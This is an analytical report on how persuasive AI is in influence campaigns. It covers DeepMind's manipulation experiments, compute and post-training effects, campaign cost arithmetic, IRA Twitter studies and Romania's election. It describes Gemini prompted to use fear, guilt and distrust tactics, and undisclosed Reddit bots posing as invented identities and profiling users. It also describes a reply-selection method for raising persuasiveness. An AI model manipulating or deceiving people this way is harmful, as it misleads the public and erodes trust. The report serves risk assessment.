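*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine Google DeepMind experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The study is relevant to the company's threshold for harmful manipulation. Participants made decisions about public policy, investments or health supplements after reading one-sided information cards or talking with Gemini 3 Pro. Two versions of the model had the same kind of hidden goal, but one was told not to deceive and the other was told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt.

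Instructions to manipulate changed the model's behaviour a great deal. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8% when it had only the goal. The effect on people was less consistent. The study's published counts give these shares for participants who began on the opposite side and switched:

| Subject | Information cards | AI with a goal only | AI told to manipulate |
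|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On public policy, the version told to manipulate gave more than three times as many manipulative replies as the other version, but people did not switch significantly more often. On health, the instruction to manipulate did make a significant difference. Across all three subjects and four outcomes, the manipulative version did significantly better in three of 12 comparisons, all of which concerned beliefs rather than what people did. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model manipulates does not consistently predict how well it succeeds.

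The results for individual tactics were also mixed. Attempts to sow distrust of other people or institutions were correlated with more belief change, and appeals to fear and guilt with less. The tactics may not have caused these differences, since the model may have used fear and guilt when someone was already resisting. A language model also identified the tactics, and it agreed with human raters on only 57% of a set of difficult cases. Labeling errors could hide a real relationship. The comparison between the two versions of Gemini is stronger evidence because it used random assignment.

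The study also reports large differences between countries, especially between India and the other two. But the researchers combined participants who saw cards with those who talked to the AI, so the differences may reflect how readily people in each country change their answers or agree to donate, regardless of what persuades them.

A developer therefore can't measure persuasive effect by counting manipulative messages in a transcript. Counts from simulated conversations may be even less reliable. When language models played the participants, the version told to manipulate did so in 64.5% of its replies, about twice the rate with real people. The study also excludes the use of AI to produce campaign content, so it doesn't measure what campaign tests leave out.

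### Scale, training, prompts and personal data

A high campaign task score would be indirect evidence of persuasive power if more capable models were reliably more persuasive, since capable models also tend to do well on campaign tasks. The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues give limited support to a link between capability and persuasiveness. Across all their models, each tenfold increase in training compute went with a 1.6-point gain in persuasive effect. The pattern held when the researchers gave open models identical post-training, the further training that shapes how a model responds. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, the gain was 0.3 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9.

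Post-training could matter more than size. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size. The researchers also trained a separate model to predict which reply would change a person's mind, and had it choose among at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This raised the persuasive effect of a Llama model with eight billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, from about six points to nine, making it about as persuasive as the August version of GPT-4o. An operator could use the same method without using any of the models that large developers test.

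Among commercial models, persuasiveness only loosely follows general ability. Grok 4 scored 50.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of expert knowledge, about twice what OpenAI's o3 had scored a few months earlier. Yet it was the least persuasive model overall in the experiments by Chen, Kalla and Le, where Claude models were the most persuasive. There is also little sign that models became much more persuasive between 2025 and 2026. The models that beat the debaters moved people by about 14 points, slightly less than the 15.9 estimated for the best combination a year earlier, although the two studies used different issues.

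The effect of instructions depends on the model. In the 2025 experiments, telling a model to argue with facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with telling it to be persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le used the same instruction and found no overall benefit. It helped some models slightly but cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 percentage points to 12.7. A test that uses one prompt for every model may therefore rank them by how well that prompt suits them.

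These results show a smaller benefit from personalization, which means adapting an argument to what the model knows about a person, than its reputation suggests. Providing information such as a participant's initial opinion, age and party added 0.4 points on average and never more than one point. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites a much larger result from a 2025 study by Salvi and colleagues, in which GPT-4 with personal information had 81.2% higher odds of persuading someone than a human without it. That comparison changes both the persuader and the information, so it can't isolate the benefit of personalization. The study also reports a 64.4% success rate, which appears to be the same result in another form, since odds of 1.812 to 1 are a probability of 64.4%.

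The size of each effect can be set against what a campaign task score would probably pick up. The effects are from the 2025 experiments, and the last column is an inference, because Anthropic has not published its rubric:

| Change | Gain in persuasive effect | Would a campaign task score register it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more training compute | 1.6 points | Probably, because larger models tend to handle long tasks better |
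| Newer post-training of GPT-4o | 3.5 points | Only if it also improved the model's work on campaign tasks |
| Choosing replies by predicted persuasion | 2.3 points for Llama models, 0.6 for companies' models | Barely, unless simulated readers react as real ones do |
| Instructions to argue with facts | 2.3 points | Only if the test used those instructions |
| Personalization | 0.4 points | Probably, if the rubric rewards targeting |

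Targeting is a visible campaign step, and Anthropic names it in its definition of Tier 2. A rubric could easily give several points for dividing an audience into groups and writing for each one, even though personalization had the smallest measured effect of the five. A grader would have little to notice in the reply-selection method, because the resulting posts might look much like any others.

A model can be good at persuading people and still do poorly at influence campaign tasks. The helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.6 fell well short in Anthropic's April campaign test, yet the same model easily outdid professional canvassers in the Save the Children experiment. A model that refuses campaign tasks may still agree to argue a political position. Claude models refuse Anthropic's campaign scenarios, but in the first experiment by Chen, Kalla and Le, every chatbot, including Claude, agreed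 to argue its assigned side of the minimum wage or immigration question.

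## From paid study participants to a real public

People in a persuasion experiment have agreed to take part, and they answer questions about the message minutes after receiving it. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the conversations in their study, which lasted a median of 14 minutes, would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. A campaign has to influence people who have not agreed to take part in anything. They may scroll past the message, hear the opposite from a friend, forget it within days, or accept it and still not vote.

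### How an effect disappears

A trial in Texas shows how large these combined losses can be. In earlier survey experiments, messages about how officials protect elections had raised trust considerably. Kousser and colleagues tested similar messages in a real campaign before the 2024 US presidential election, according to Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust*. The trial covered about 148,000 voters around Houston whom a machine-learning model had classified as conservatives likely to be sceptical of how officials run elections. A random half received online videos, text messages, television spots, display ads and postcards.

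The campaign did not raise turnout. Kousser and colleagues also surveyed about 6,400 of the voters a month after it began. They found no increase in general confidence in elections and no drop in beliefs about illegal voting by non-citizens, though trust in postal voting may have risen slightly. These results don't show how many voters ignored the messages and how many read them without believing them. The campaign also targeted an unusually sceptical audience.

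Researchers at UC San Diego tested the effects of opposing messages and forgetting separately. They showed people a government video on election security, and some of those people then watched a video of Donald Trump alleging voter fraud. The government video raised trust even when Trump's video followed it. The gain had disappeared a week later, so in this case forgetting weakened the effect more than the opposing message did.

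On social media, opponents often reply directly below a post. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026) describes a Facebook field experiment in which ads on a divisive issue appeared with real users' comments. Ads with opposing comments drew significantly more interactions and link clicks than ads with supportive ones. An operator who judged posts by engagement would count opposing comments as a success, regardless of how they affected readers' opinions.

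Engagement doesn't guarantee action either. *Null effects of social media ads on voter registration* (Unan et al., 2024) reports three randomised trials of online ads in the UK. The ads reached many people and got relatively high engagement but did not change registration among the under-registered groups they were meant to help.

### Exposure and acceptance

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, following the political scientist John Zaller. A voter has to receive a message before deciding whether to accept it. In the four-factor chain, receiving covers reach and attention, and accepting covers persuasive effect. Most AI experiments measure only acceptance, because the researchers make sure that participants receive the message.

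To measure acceptance, Chen and colleagues recruited 5,198 people through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money. Some talked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued for in-state college tuition for immigrants without legal status. Others watched either a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case or an unrelated video. The chatbot raised support for immigrants' access to college benefits by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and the teacher's video by 0.35. Five weeks later, a little over half of each effect remained.

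In half of the conversations, the chatbot claimed to be a human teacher. This made no difference to how much people's opinions changed, so it did not help with acceptance. Pretending to be human might still help a covert campaign with exposure, if people are more willing to answer a human stranger than a bot.

The researchers then tried to find people who would talk to the chatbot outside a survey. They spent $199.74 on Meta ads, which reached 14,523 accounts. Of those, 650 clicked and 55 wrote at least one message. Another ad offered $1 for a conversation and reached 8,253 users, but only 73 of them (0.9%) wrote two or more messages. In 59% of the conversations that opened, the user typed nothing.

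### The price of a persuaded voter

Chen and colleagues combined the two steps into a price:

cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person ÷ share of those people persuaded

Their estimates look favourable to AI:

| Method | Cost per person | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-skippable YouTube ad | $0.05 | 0.05 percentage points | $100 |
| Chatbot, people recruited through Meta ads | $3.68 | 5 percentage points | $74 |
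| Chatbot, Meta ads plus a $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 percentage points | $53 |
| Chatbot, people recruited through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 percentage points | $48 |

AI comes out cheaper only because of the third column. In the survey experiment, the video and the chatbot had almost the same effect, about five points after five weeks. Chen and colleagues then asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the video's effect would survive if it ran as a real YouTube ad. The median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%. The researchers used the lowest answer, 1%, for the video but assumed that all of the chatbot's effect would survive.

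They chose the lowest figure because real campaigns often have minimal effects and experts tend to overrate persuasion. These good reasons for pessimism also apply to chatbots. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, since people recruited through Prolific engaged with it more willingly than people recruited through Meta. Their calculation also assumes that someone who typed a single message was affected as much as someone who had a typical conversation, in which participants wrote four.

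If the ad keeps 14% of its effect, the experts' median, it costs about $7 per persuaded voter. If the chatbot also keeps 14%, it costs between $340 and $530 per persuaded voter. The chatbot may well keep a larger share, because someone who chooses to type replies is probably paying more attention than someone waiting for a YouTube video to start. But each conversation costs 48 to 74 times as much as showing the ad once. To match the ad's cost per persuaded voter, the chatbot would have to keep a share at least 48 times as large, which is impossible if the ad keeps 14% because that share would exceed 100%.

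The comparison also depends on the price of advertising. Chen and colleagues used $50 per 1,000 views, a price practitioners reported from the 2024 election. Google's figures were $2.70 to $8.10. At those prices, the ad would cost $5 to $16 per persuaded voter even if it kept only 1% of its effect. Better models narrow the gap only slightly. In the 2026 benchmark by Chen, Kalla and Le, newer chatbots had about one and a half times the effect of a campaign video, which would cut their cost per persuaded voter by a third.

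The term "persuaded voter" also overstates the result. The experiment measured support for an immigration policy, not votes, and the researchers did not measure opinion change among the people they recruited through Meta. Persuasion probably has a larger effect on views of a fairly unfamiliar tuition policy than on the choice of a president.

Chen and colleagues concluded that conventional persuasion was much easier to scale. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough for 5,500 votes under the researchers' assumptions. A month of YouTube ads could reach 42 million people and win 21,000 votes. Showing the paid Meta ad to 130 million Americans would win 57,000 votes, but only if the public responded to a political operator as readily as it had to a university.

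These prices don't apply to a network of fake accounts, which can post in existing groups without buying ads but has other costs, such as replacing banned accounts and paying for access to an audience. The useful figure would be the network's total cost divided by the number of people who read its posts. Judging by the operations described in takedown reports, the number of readers is often small.

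### What ordinary campaigns achieve

Political scientists have tested conventional campaigning on real voters for decades. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 field experiments and found an average effect of zero on which candidate Americans chose. They added nine experiments of their own, which greatly increased the evidence on personal contact, and again found an average effect of zero.

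They did find exceptions. Contact months before an election could change preferences if researchers measured them immediately, but the effect faded before election day. Campaigns also had some success when they put unusual effort into finding persuadable voters and the opposing candidate held unusually unpopular positions. Mother Jones, summarising the research, attributed the general failure to the strength of party cues, since voters who know a candidate's party need little other information. The estimate of zero effect is therefore a better guide to a presidential race than to a referendum or a primary, where party labels help less. Many of the AI experiments concern policies that participants may hardly have thought about, which is one reason their effects are so much larger.

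Advertising studies have found similar results. Coppock and colleagues pooled 59 randomised experiments on political ads and found small effects regardless of the message, sender or audience. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) then tested online ads in a real election by randomly choosing which Florida precincts received them. The ads appeared more than 1.1 million times and had a very small estimated effect on the Democratic share of the vote.

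*A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) tested an entire advertising programme, which spent $8.9 million over eight months on social media ads against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden during the 2020 presidential election. The trial included two million people in five battleground states who seemed persuadable. The ads had no detectable effect on average turnout. Turnout rose by 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Biden and fell by 0.3 points among people who leaned towards Trump, but the second estimate had a standard error of 0.3 points and is compatible with no change.

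This result bears directly on Anthropic's voter suppression scenario. A professional programme with millions of dollars and eight months may have kept about three in every 1,000 of the other side's supporters from voting, or it may have kept none. Ballots are secret, so the researchers could not measure whether the ads changed anyone's choice of candidate.

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026), in *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, did the reverse and tested the effect of removing ads. For six weeks before the 2020 election, Meta removed all political ads from the feeds of a random subset of 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. The average Facebook user in the control group saw 132 political ads in that time. Removing the ads had no detectable effect on turnout, political knowledge, polarisation or how participants felt about Trump.

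Part of the explanation is that only 26% of the presidential ads on Facebook were meant to persuade, while 46% were meant to raise donations. Campaigns mostly showed ads to their own supporters, and undecided voters saw fewer political ads than people who had already made up their minds. The study is therefore stronger evidence about how campaigns used Facebook in 2020 than about what a campaign aimed at undecided voters could have achieved.

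Cheap ads can be worth buying even when their effect on the whole electorate is too small to measure in a trial with tens of thousands of people. Allcott and colleagues estimate that $1,000 of advertising produced 14 net votes, with an uncertainty range of roughly zero to 30, counting a voter who switches candidates as two votes. Chen and colleagues estimated that YouTube ads cost $100 per persuaded voter, or ten votes per $1,000, which is within that range.

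### AI in real campaigns

Campaigns began using AI to talk with voters before anyone had published a comparable field trial. Ahead of Wisconsin's April 2026 Supreme Court election, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, sent texts from a virtual assistant to more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. Just over 10,000 replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Taylor won easily, but the group reported no comparison with similar voters who got no texts. If the 10,000 conversations had the five-point effect that Chen and colleagues assumed, they produced about 500 votes.

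Another company, Vector Political, sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, according to its partner Marty Santalucia in NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*. He also said that 5–10% of people respond, so most responses apparently don't become conversations.

These are the companies' and campaigners' own figures, but they agree surprisingly well with the Meta experiment. In all three cases, about one person in 100 entered a conversation. With so few people taking part, AI conversations can shift average opinion less than ordinary posts do, even if they have larger effects on the people who have them. If 1% of the people a campaign contacts have a conversation that moves them ten points, the average shift among everyone contacted is 0.1 points. A post that moves its readers only three points produces an average shift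 of 0.3 points if 10% of the people who see it read it.

A randomised trial planned for Brazil's elections in October 2026 should improve the evidence. The University of Virginia's *Testing Digital Interventions to Strengthen Electoral Trust* (2026) proposes short AI conversations on WhatsApp with people who are sceptical of electoral institutions, to measure whether conspiracy beliefs fall. The trial would test acceptance in an app people use every day. But participants would have agreed to the conversation, so the trial would provide little evidence about how many people an uninvited message could reach.

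### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers tested AI persuasion on people who didn't know they were in an experiment. They secretly ran AI accounts on ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum that Chen, Chen and Li used to test simulated readers. Posters there award a "delta" to a reply that changed or significantly challenged their view. The accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, about one for every 13 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

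The accounts claimed personal experiences that the models had invented. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one that posed as a male survivor of statutory rape, another that wrote as a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter, and a third that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. For some comments, a language model first guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their Reddit history. Language models wrote all the comments, and the researchers reviewed each one for harmful content.

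When the forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, the main objection was that its subjects had never consented. The experiment also broke the forum's rules against undisclosed AI comments. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, who called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell, argued that it had harmed the forum itself, because members could no longer trust that they were debating people. Reddit banned the accounts and considered legal action.

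The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but argued that the question was important enough to justify it. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning. It declined to block publication, judging the risks minimal and the insights important, but the team abandoned the study after the backlash.

PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* repeated the claim that AI posts were three to six times more persuasive than human ones. If that ratio applies to the overall rate of deltas, between 1.3% and 2.6% of ordinary comments earned one. But ordinary commenters may write in a hurry or arrive after the poster has stopped reading. Unless the researchers randomly assigned posters to receive human or AI replies of similar length and timing, much of the ratio could reflect effort and speed. Those would still be advantages for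 AI, but they wouldn't mean that its arguments were several times better.

A delta is also a weaker outcome than a change measured in a survey. It doesn't record how far someone moved, whether they still held the new view a week later, or whether they merely found the argument interesting. People on this forum ask for counter-arguments and then read them, which removes most of the problem of getting an audience to see the message. The data support the modest conclusion that AI comments, with human review and false identities, could win public concessions from unpaid strangers who had asked for a debate.

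Unlike takedown reports, the experiment also shows how many accounts the operators started with. Reddit's automated filters eventually "shadowbanned" 21 of the 34 accounts, according to a copy of the 404 Media article on Administrata. A shadowban hides an account's posts from other users without telling its owner. Only 38% of the accounts escaped the filters, even though the campaign was small and people checked every comment. If Reddit had hidden some of the 1,783 comments, the rate of deltas per visible comment was higher than one in 13.

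### The chain with numbers

The four-factor chain shows how these losses combine. Suppose a campaign reaches 2% of the public, a tenth of those people take the message in, it moves them by three points on a 100-point scale, and 40% of the effect remains on polling day:

0.02 × 0.10 × 3 points × 0.40 = 0.0024 points

The table compares this with two other invented campaigns:

| Campaign | Reach | Attention | Effect on people who take it in | Persistence | Average change |
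|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little-known accounts | 2% | 10% | 3 points | 40% | 0.0024 points |
| The same accounts with a far more persuasive message | 2% | 10% | 15.9 points | 40% | 0.013 points |
| Popular outlets with the original message | 30% | 50% | 3 points | 40% | 0.18 points |

There is a reason for each of these figures, though none is a forecast. A reach of 2% would be high for many disclosed operations. Attention of 10% is close to 14%, the median estimate that Chen and colleagues' experts gave for a YouTube ad, although the experts were also allowing for other losses. Persistence of 40% matches what earlier experiments found after a month. If the campaign ended six months before the vote and only 14% of the effect remained, the popular outlets' result would fall from 0.18 points to 0.06.

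The popular outlets change public opinion 75 times as much as the little-known accounts do with the same message, yet a model could earn the same task score for running either campaign. The accounts could not make up the difference by writing better, because their message would have to move people 225 points on a 100-point scale. They would still be far behind if it moved people 15.9 points, the effect Hackenburg and colleagues estimated for the most persuasive AI conversations.

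*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, an essay on online influence, argues that there is less room to improve a message's persuasiveness than its reach. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely even tens of times more persuasive than average ones.

### Close elections and small audiences

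How much an average shift of 0.0024 points matters depends on who moved and how close the decision was. In a country of ten million voters whose opinions are spread evenly along the scale, a shift of 0.0024 points would carry 240 people across the midpoint, and a shift of 0.18 points would carry 18,000. Each person who switches between two candidates changes the margin by two votes, so the margins would move by 480 and 36,000 votes. Real opinions about candidates cluster near the ends of the scale, which would make both numbers smaller.

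Coppock made a similar point about television ads in *Political ads have little persuasive power* (2020), arguing that small effects "could make the difference between winning and losing a close election". The arithmetic is right, but it proves less than it seems to, because other factors, such as heavy rain in one city, could also change the result of a race decided by 400 votes, just as a campaign that gains 480 votes could. Operators also have to choose their target before they know which race will be that close.

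Concentrating the campaign makes this easier. In the example, the little-known accounts reached 2% of ten million people, and a tenth of those took the message in, leaving 20,000 attentive readers. If all 20,000 live in one constituency of 50,000 voters, the average shift there is 0.48 points. The national average shift is still 0.0024 points and the margin still moves by 480 votes, but all of those votes are now in a single seat.

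The hard part of persuasion is finding people who will change their minds. In *What campaigns need to know about the difficulty of persuading*, Kalla and Broockman describe how the canvassing organisation Working America ran early field experiments to learn which voters were persuadable. Those voters remained persuadable until election day. In one state, targeting them produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than targeting by polls, experience and intuition. Choosing the right people had a much larger effect here than adapting the argument to each person did in the largest AI study, where it added only 0.4 points.

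Working America found those people by testing its message on real voters and measuring who changed their minds. A model in a sandbox has no real voters to test its message on. A covert operator would also have trouble running a proper trial, because it would have to survey the people it is trying to deceive without arousing their suspicion.

The extreme case is an audience of a few people. Suppose a persona befriends one member of a 15-person committee and shifts that member's opinion by 15 points, while the other 14 members' opinions stay the same. The committee's average opinion changes by only one point, but if the other members are split seven to seven, that one member decides the vote.

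## Measured effects of past campaigns on opinion

Researchers can also study past influence operations by finding people who came across the fake accounts and checking whether their opinions or votes changed. They have done this most thoroughly for the Internet Research Agency (IRA), an organisation closely linked to the Russian government, whose staff posed as Americans on social media before and after the 2016 US presidential election. Two research teams matched its Twitter accounts with survey answers. Neither found an effect on opinion, though their studies could not have detected a very small one.

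### The Internet Research Agency on Twitter

Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency’s impact on the political attitudes*, studied 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter at least three times a week. The survey firm YouGov interviewed them in October and November 2017. Twitter gave the researchers a list of 4,256 IRA accounts, so they could see which participants had interacted with one, for example by following it, liking its posts or having a friend who mentioned it.

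About 19% of the sample had interacted with an IRA account. Estimating an effect required people whose first contact fell between the two surveys, and there were only 44. The researchers compared them with 1,106 people who had had no contact. None of the six outcomes, which covered hostility towards the other party, political ideology and the political accounts each person followed, changed significantly more in one group than in the other.

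Bail and colleagues then looked at a longer period, from February 2016 to April 2018, for which they had only a five-point ideology scale. This gave them 213 people who had interacted with an IRA account at least once, 67 of them at least three times. They still found no effect. The people most likely to interact with the accounts already followed mostly politicians and commentators from their own side, so they had little room to become more partisan. On average, only 0.1% of these people's likes, mentions and retweets involved IRA accounts.

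The main comparison came a year after the election, when Twitter had already cut the number of IRA accounts active on a typical day from about 300 to 100. The comparison also left out independents and did not measure votes.

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, studied the 2016 US election. YouGov surveyed 1,496 Americans in April 2016, again just before the vote, and again after it to ask how they had voted. The researchers collected every post made over eight months by the accounts these people followed, about 1.2 billion in total, and searched them for content from the Internet Research Agency.

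An estimated 32 million American Twitter users, or 63% of the total, had at least one post from Russia's Internet Research Agency (IRA) in their timelines. Exposure was very uneven. One per cent of survey respondents, about 15 people, accounted for 70% of it, and 10% accounted for 98%. People who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many IRA posts in their timelines as Democrats or independents did. In the final month, respondents had an average of four IRA posts a day (the median was zero), compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

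Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's views on eight issues, their ideology, how far apart they thought the candidates were, or their votes. Their model predicted that exposure lowered the vote for Donald Trump by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to 0.78.

Even at the top of that interval, 0.78%, the IRA's effect would have been too small to decide Wisconsin, which Trump won by 0.77 points, assuming that the state resembled the country and that Twitter users voted at the same rate as everyone else. The estimate applies only to Twitter users, who were about 21% of American adults. If 0.78% of them had switched from Hillary Clinton to Trump, the margin among them would have moved by 1.56 points, and the margin among all voters by about 0.33, less than half of what Clinton needed in Wisconsin.

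The researchers could see which posts were in a person's timeline but not which ones the person read. Most of the exposed people were committed Republicans, so the study provides little evidence of how the same posts would have affected undecided voters. It doesn't cover Facebook, where the IRA was also active, or the hacking of politicians' emails.

Some evidence does suggest an effect. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* cites a working paper which found that Twitter users changed how often they tweeted, and in what tone, after automated IRA accounts contacted them. The result is described as correlational, and people can tweet more angrily without changing their opinions.

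### What a study of a given size can detect

A null result means that the researchers could not distinguish the effect from zero. Whether that is good evidence of no effect depends on statistical power, the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if it exists. The same null result can be strong evidence against a large effect but weak evidence against a small one.

To compare the share of people who support something in two randomly assigned groups, researchers can estimate the number of people they need in each group with this formula:

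n ≈ 2 × p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Here p is the share expected to support it and d is the difference the researchers want to detect, both as fractions. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, which gives a false alarm one time in 20 when there is no real difference. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, which means the study detects a real difference of size d four times out of five. For a one-point difference in a race close to 50–50, the calculation is 2 × 0.25 × 7.84 ÷ 0.0001 = 39,200.

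Because d is squared, halving the difference quadruples the number of people:

| Difference to detect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 5 points | about 1,600 |
| 1 point | about 39,200 |
| 0.5 points | about 156,800 |
| 0.18 points | about 1.2 million |
| 0.0024 points | about 6.8 billion |

The last two rows use the results of the invented campaigns in the previous section, treated as differences in the share of people who support something. No experiment could detect the effect of the little-known accounts, because its two groups together would need more people than there are on Earth. Researchers can estimate an effect that small only by measuring its parts and multiplying them.

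The formula applies to a single comparison between two groups. Researchers who survey the same people twice need fewer respondents, because most people give similar answers both times, which reduces noise in the comparison. This is how Eady and colleagues could estimate the change in votes to within about a point with only 1,496 people.

Bail and colleagues had a much harder time detecting small effects, because one of their groups had only 44 people. In a simple comparison of two averages, groups of 44 and 1,106 give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.43 standard deviations. If changes in people's feelings about the other party, measured on a 100-point scale, had a standard deviation of 20 points, that effect would be almost nine points. A conversation with a recent AI model moves opinions by about ten points, so this comparison might have missed an effect even if the IRA accounts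 were nearly as persuasive as a chatbot. The researchers used a more elaborate statistical model, but the small group still limited what they could detect.

A better way to interpret a null result is to ask which effects it rules out. Eady and colleagues did this with equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out an effect above a chosen size. For 17 of their 18 measures of issue positions and perceived polarisation, they rejected a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations. They also cite a field experiment in which targeted issue ads had an effect of about 0.01 standard deviations, so their results are compatible with an IRA effect ten times as large as that of the ads. The study is good evidence that Russian tweets did not transform American opinion, but it can't show that they had less effect than ordinary advertising.

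A larger sample would not solve every problem, because nobody assigned the IRA's posts at random. If people who followed accounts that shared the posts were already moving towards Trump, the posts would look persuasive even if they had no effect. If those people were already moving away from him, that could hide a real effect. Surveying the same people twice controls for traits that stay the same, such as age, but not for changes already under way. Bail and colleagues note that a field experiment with troll-style messages would be the most valid test but highly unethical.

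### Vaccine stories on Facebook

In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) estimated how much each story lowered people's willingness to get a COVID-19 vaccine, then multiplied that effect by the story's number of views.

Researchers ran two survey experiments with 18,725 Americans, testing 130 vaccine-related items. A single item that fact-checkers had debunked lowered the share of people who intended to get vaccinated by an average of 1.5 percentage points, according to VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation*. The best predictor of an item's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was harmful to health. Once the researchers accounted for that, whether the item was true made no significant difference.

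The researchers then used human ratings and machine learning to predict the effect of 13,206 vaccine-related links that Facebook users had shared widely in the first three months of 2021. According to Facebook's data, the links had 2.7 billion views in total, but those that fact-checkers had flagged as false or misleading had only 8.7 million, or 0.3%.

The flagged links had little effect overall because they were viewed so rarely. They received 8.7 million views across Facebook's 233 million American users, or about 0.037 per user (one view for every 27 people). At 1.5 points per view, the average fall would be roughly 0.06 points. CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* reports that the researchers' own estimate, which uses a separate prediction for each link, was 0.05 points. The estimate for unflagged links that raised doubts about the vaccine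 was 2.28 points, about 46 times as large.

The most-viewed link was a story from a well-regarded news outlet about a doctor who died two weeks after being vaccinated. The article said the cause of death was uncertain, but its headline implied the vaccine was to blame. According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), the story had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links combined. By the same rough arithmetic, it would have reduced vaccination intentions as much as all those links together if each view lowered them by only 0.24 points.

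Facebook shows flagged posts to fewer people, so their small audience was partly a result of the fact-checking. Without flagging, the more persuasive falsehoods might have had far more views, so the estimate doesn't mean that flagging is pointless.

Allen and colleagues estimated that about three million more Americans would have been vaccinated if nobody had seen the vaccine-sceptical links. The true figure could be lower, because an effect measured in a survey may be weaker, or fade, in ordinary life. It could also be higher, because the data covered only links and the estimate leaves out any effect of photos, videos and text posts. This figure is much less certain than the ranking of the two kinds of content, since an error that applied equally to both would not change the ratio of 46 to 1.

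False content isn't necessarily the most important content to count when assessing an influence operation. An operator who persuades one large newspaper to print a misleading headline might achieve more than one who publishes thousands of invented stories. The vaccine study doesn't show how often operators manage this, because most of the harmful views it found came from ordinary journalism.

### Romania's annulled election

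Romania's 2024 presidential election is the strongest apparent counterexample to these small effects. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, won the first round on November 24. On December 4, then-president Klaus Iohannis declassified intelligence alleging that Russia had organised thousands of social media accounts to promote Georgescu. Two days later, the Constitutional Court annulled the vote, as Newsday (2024) reported. Voters elected Nicușor Dan, the pro-European mayor of Bucharest, in the May 2025 rerun.

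There is substantial evidence of coordination. *The Great Data Standoff (2025)*, a paper on researchers' access to platform data, uses journalists' investigations and intelligence documents to describe three methods on TikTok. A network of accounts produced fake engagement, which triggered the platform's search recommendations. Influencers joined an undisclosed campaign that described the qualities of an ideal candidate without naming one. Supporters promoted political content using the gifts that viewers can send during livestreams. These methods need organisation and money, but none requires a language model.

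TikTok said that in late November it had removed a network of 78 accounts that operated from Romania and promoted Georgescu, according to the University of Portsmouth's *Why Romania's election was annulled and what happens next*. It also reported removing nearly 45 million fake likes since September 2024. That figure covers all of TikTok in Romania, not just one candidate's videos, and doesn't measure how many real people watched any video.

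Six months after the annulment of Romania's 2024 presidential election, Šlerka wrote that prosecutors had accused Georgescu's main supporter of buying votes, but that nobody had yet proved that Russia was involved in the campaign (*Step by Step Through Călin Georgescu’s TikTok Campaign Playbook*, 2025). In September 2025 the general prosecutor, Alex Florența, said that Russia had run a large campaign with bots and trolls (Romania Insider, *Romania’s cancelled 2024 presidential elections influenced by Russia, general prosecutor says*, 2025).

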